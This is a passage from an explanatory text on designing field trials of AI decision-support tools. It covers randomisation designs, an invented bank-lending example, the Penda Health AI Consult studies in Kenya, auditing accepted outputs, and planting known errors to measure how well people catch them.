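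Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, with the same rate of false alarms in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2 per cent reduction in reading work. MASAI is good evidence for the whole package, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the number of readers and how much from the help with detection. It also doesn't support letting an AI decide cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

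### Comparing a display with a filter

The bank could compare the two uses by randomly assigning branches to three groups. All get the same AI. One group sees only its advice, another also sees the uncertainty estimate on every application, and in the third the estimate decides which applications reach an officer. These invented results are for one month at one branch:

| | Advice alone | Estimate displayed | Estimate as filter |
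|---|---|---|---|
| Applications officers see | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Wrong outputs they correct | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Right outputs they overturn | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong decisions on all 1,000 | 27 | 24 | 19 |

Researchers have to count wrong decisions on all 1,000 applications, including those officers didn't see. The AI alone would have made 20 wrong decisions. If researchers looked only at the applications officers saw, the filter group would seem to catch 50 per cent of errors and the display group 30 per cent. Out of all 20 errors, the filter group caught 35 per cent and the display group 30 per cent. Because this difference is small, the filter's main benefit in this example is that officers overturn fewer correct outputs.

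The result also depends on what the bank does with the time it saves. If officers keep the same hours, they have more than three times as long for each application, but if the bank cuts their hours, they may work as hastily as before. A trial with enough branches could test the filter under both arrangements, to separate the effect of extra time from the effect of seeing errors more often.

Letting an untested filter make real decisions would put applicants at risk. During the trial, a separate team can decide on the 700 applications while the researchers record what the AI would have done.

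### Whom to randomise, and when to switch

| Design | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise officers | A display that each person uses alone | Colleagues share what they learn |
| Randomise teams or branches | Courses, filters and shared queues of work | Needs many branches |
| Stepped wedge | A tool that every branch will get in the end | Changes over time can look like effects |
| Alternate periods with and without the tool | A display that works at once and is easy to switch off | Learning carries over |

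Randomising officers gives the most precise comparison if they work independently. But an officer with the tool may tell a colleague without it that the AI is often wrong about new clients. Suppose the tool raises the share of errors caught by 10 percentage points, and colleagues without it gain a third of that from such conversations. The trial would then measure a gain of only 6.67 points. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 2.25 times as many officers, (10 ÷ 6.67)², and the estimate would still be too low.

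Randomising whole branches avoids most of this contamination, but officers at the same branch tend to perform alike. With five officers per branch and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the trial needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many officers as it would if their results were independent, which is still better than 2.25 times as many. For similar reasons, *An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults*, a trial of training and video aids for cancer care, randomised clinics instead of clinicians.

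In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen time:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | Advice alone | With tool | With tool | With tool |
| Branch B | Advice alone | Advice alone | With tool | With tool |
| Branch C | Advice alone | Advice alone | Advice alone | With tool |

If the bank stops offering a risky type of loan in July, errors will fall at every branch. A before-and-after comparison at branch B would make the tool seem responsible for this fall. In the stepped wedge, branch C shows how much errors fell without the tool. But by October every branch has the tool, so none is left for comparison. And with only three branches, one unusual manager can distort the result.

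The stepped-wedge design suits organisations that can't introduce a system everywhere at once. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* used it for this reason to test an AI that writes clinical notes. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a stepped-wedge trial in four hospitals that finished recruiting in March 2026, with the first results expected to be submitted in 2027. The trial compares wards with and without the AI's warnings, whereas every branch in the table starts with the AI's advice.

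A design that alternates periods needs the fewest branches. The bank could switch the display on or off each week in random order, so that each branch is its own control. This works poorly for a course, or for a display that teaches officers something they remember the following week.

### Two field studies in Nairobi

Two recent studies tested AI Consult, an AI system, at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. AI Consult used a language model, GPT-4o, to check clinicians' notes in the background. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it.

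*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply treatment errors in about 57 per cent of visits without AI and 49 per cent with it. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

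The early results support the worry about ignored warnings. AI Consult also ran invisibly for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then made the system faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their responses to alerts compared with their peers'. That share fell to 20 per cent in the group with AI and stayed at 40 per cent in the group without it.

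Clinicians with AI made 4 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13 per cent fewer afterwards. Only the clinicians with AI received coaching, so the later figure is the combined effect of the alerts and the coaching.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, without extra incentives to use the system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Expert reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. The trial was large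 enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could have missed a smaller benefit.

Contamination may have hidden some of the effect. Clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's control group may have been using AI Consult until the week before.

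Neither study tested explanations or uncertainty displays separately from the advice. The control groups saw no AI output, and each alert combined advice, a reason and a colour. The colours showed how serious a problem seemed, not how sure the AI was.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared designs with and without an uncertainty display. The display significantly lowered expert users' confidence in their decisions, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident. This was a user study of a prototype, and the paper calls for longer studies in the workplace.

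### Finding the errors that nobody noticed

A bank that reviews only the outputs its officers reject will never find the errors they accept. If 20 outputs are wrong and the officers reject 6 of them, the review will show 6 errors caught and none missed.

Part of the Kenyan trial had a similar limitation. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which couldn't show how often AI Consult overlooked a serious mistake. They judged 92 per cent of the alerts safe and appropriate, and considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. The earlier study's random sample gave some evidence of missed mistakes. Doctors found a diagnostic error in 21 per cent of the visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, compared with 46 per cent of those that ended with a red alert.

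Researchers therefore need to audit accepted outputs too. At the branch with 1,000 applications and 20 wrong outputs a month, this is what they can expect to find:

| Monthly audit | Applications checked | Wrong outputs found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 50 | 1 |
| Random 20% | 200 | 4 |
| 50 of the 300 most uncertain | 50 | 2.3 |
| All applications | 1,000 | 20 |

A random audit of 5 per cent of outputs will find about one wrong output a month in each branch, and none in about one month out of three. After a year, it will have found about 12. If officers had caught 4 of those, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 14 to 61 per cent. By the laboratory study's sample-size calculation, each group needs about 1,000 judgements of wrong outputs. Collecting that many in a year would take 83 branches per group, or 21 with a 20 per cent audit.

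Checking mostly uncertain applications finds more errors for the same work. Researchers still have to check some confident outputs, because the uncertainty estimate doesn't flag the errors among them. Each of these should get more weight to make up for checking a smaller share of them. Researchers should also run the uncertainty estimate in the background for every group, so that they can choose audit cases the same way in each.

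Auditors' mistakes matter most when real errors are rare, so a second auditor should check every error the first one reports. Even the trained doctors in the study by Korom and colleagues often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors shouldn't know which group an application came from or what the officer decided.

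Later outcomes can reveal errors that auditors would miss. MASAI counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, and the trial could rule out an increase of more than 18 per cent with AI. The trial needed over 100,000 women and several years. A bank would also have to wait to see which borrowers default, and defaults would reveal only wrong advice to approve a loan.

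### Planting errors in real work

When real errors are rare, a field study can plant some, as airports do with threats in baggage. Screening software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of real baggage, then shows security officers whether they found them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that officers at one European airport found 88 per cent of these threats. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

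The score's accuracy depends on how realistic the fake images are. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34 per cent contained either a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario. These problems affected 65 per cent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with the threat in a bag. Officers who learn to spot the flaws may score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

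Each month, a bank could mix ten old applications on which its AI was wrong into each branch's work, with the names changed and the original explanation or uncertainty estimate attached. Each branch would then have 120 known errors in a year, ten times as many as the 5 per cent audit would find, and nine branches per group would yield the 1,000 judgements. But the planted errors would also raise the error rate from 2 to 3 per cent, which may keep officers more alert than usual. All groups should receive the same planted errors, and the bank should continue a random audit so that researchers can compare how often officers catch planted and real errors.

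This needs safeguards:

- Officers know in advance that the bank plants errors, roughly how often and why, and they consent to the study. Their results don't affect pay or appraisals.
- The software removes each planted application before anyone receives a letter or money.
- Managers can pause the planting when staff are overloaded, because time spent on a fake case is time taken from a real one.
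- Hospitals use archived cases and never put wrong advice in a current patient's record.

Telling officers after each decision that an application was planted, as airports do, also trains them. If the bank wants to measure the tool's effect without this extra training, it can wait until the end of the study to tell them.

### Other changes at work

A supplier may update the AI during a trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography AI. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. In a clinic where only mammograms with the highest score get two readers, an update could improve detection without any change in how radiologists work. Researchers should keep the same version throughout the trial or update every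 group on the same day, and record the version used for each case. Agweyu and colleagues name a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but their trial began in April, so it is unclear which version the first patients' clinicians used.

The mix of cases can differ between groups even after randomisation. At one clinic in that trial, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and only 24 saw one without. Such imbalances may explain why treatment failed slightly more often with AI in the raw figures but less often after adjustment. Randomising officers separately within each branch helps, but only if the officers handle similar numbers of applications.

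Workload affects how carefully people check advice, and a tool can change the workload. If an explanation takes 30 seconds to read, officers may fall behind and rush their last applications of the day, or pass more of them to colleagues. Researchers should record time per case, queue length and number of referrals. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

Liability also matters because an uncertainty display leaves a record. An officer who approves a loan after seeing "55 per cent" may fear that her manager will use the number against her if the borrower defaults. She might then decline the application to protect herself rather than because she has found an error. Before the trial, the bank should decide who is responsible for which mistakes and apply the same rule to every group.

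People may also use a new tool eagerly for a few weeks and then lose interest, or need a few weeks to learn it. Korom and colleagues analysed the first month separately and found that the benefit grew afterwards. Researchers should report the effect month by month. A year-long trial should also test people's unaided skill, in case it declines.

Finally, people may take more care because they know someone is watching. This has little effect on the comparison if researchers watch every group equally. Penda showed personal scores only to clinicians with AI, so some of their improvement may have come from being measured. The bank could avoid this by giving all officers the same feedback, or by using only records it already keeps and withholding scores until the trial ends.
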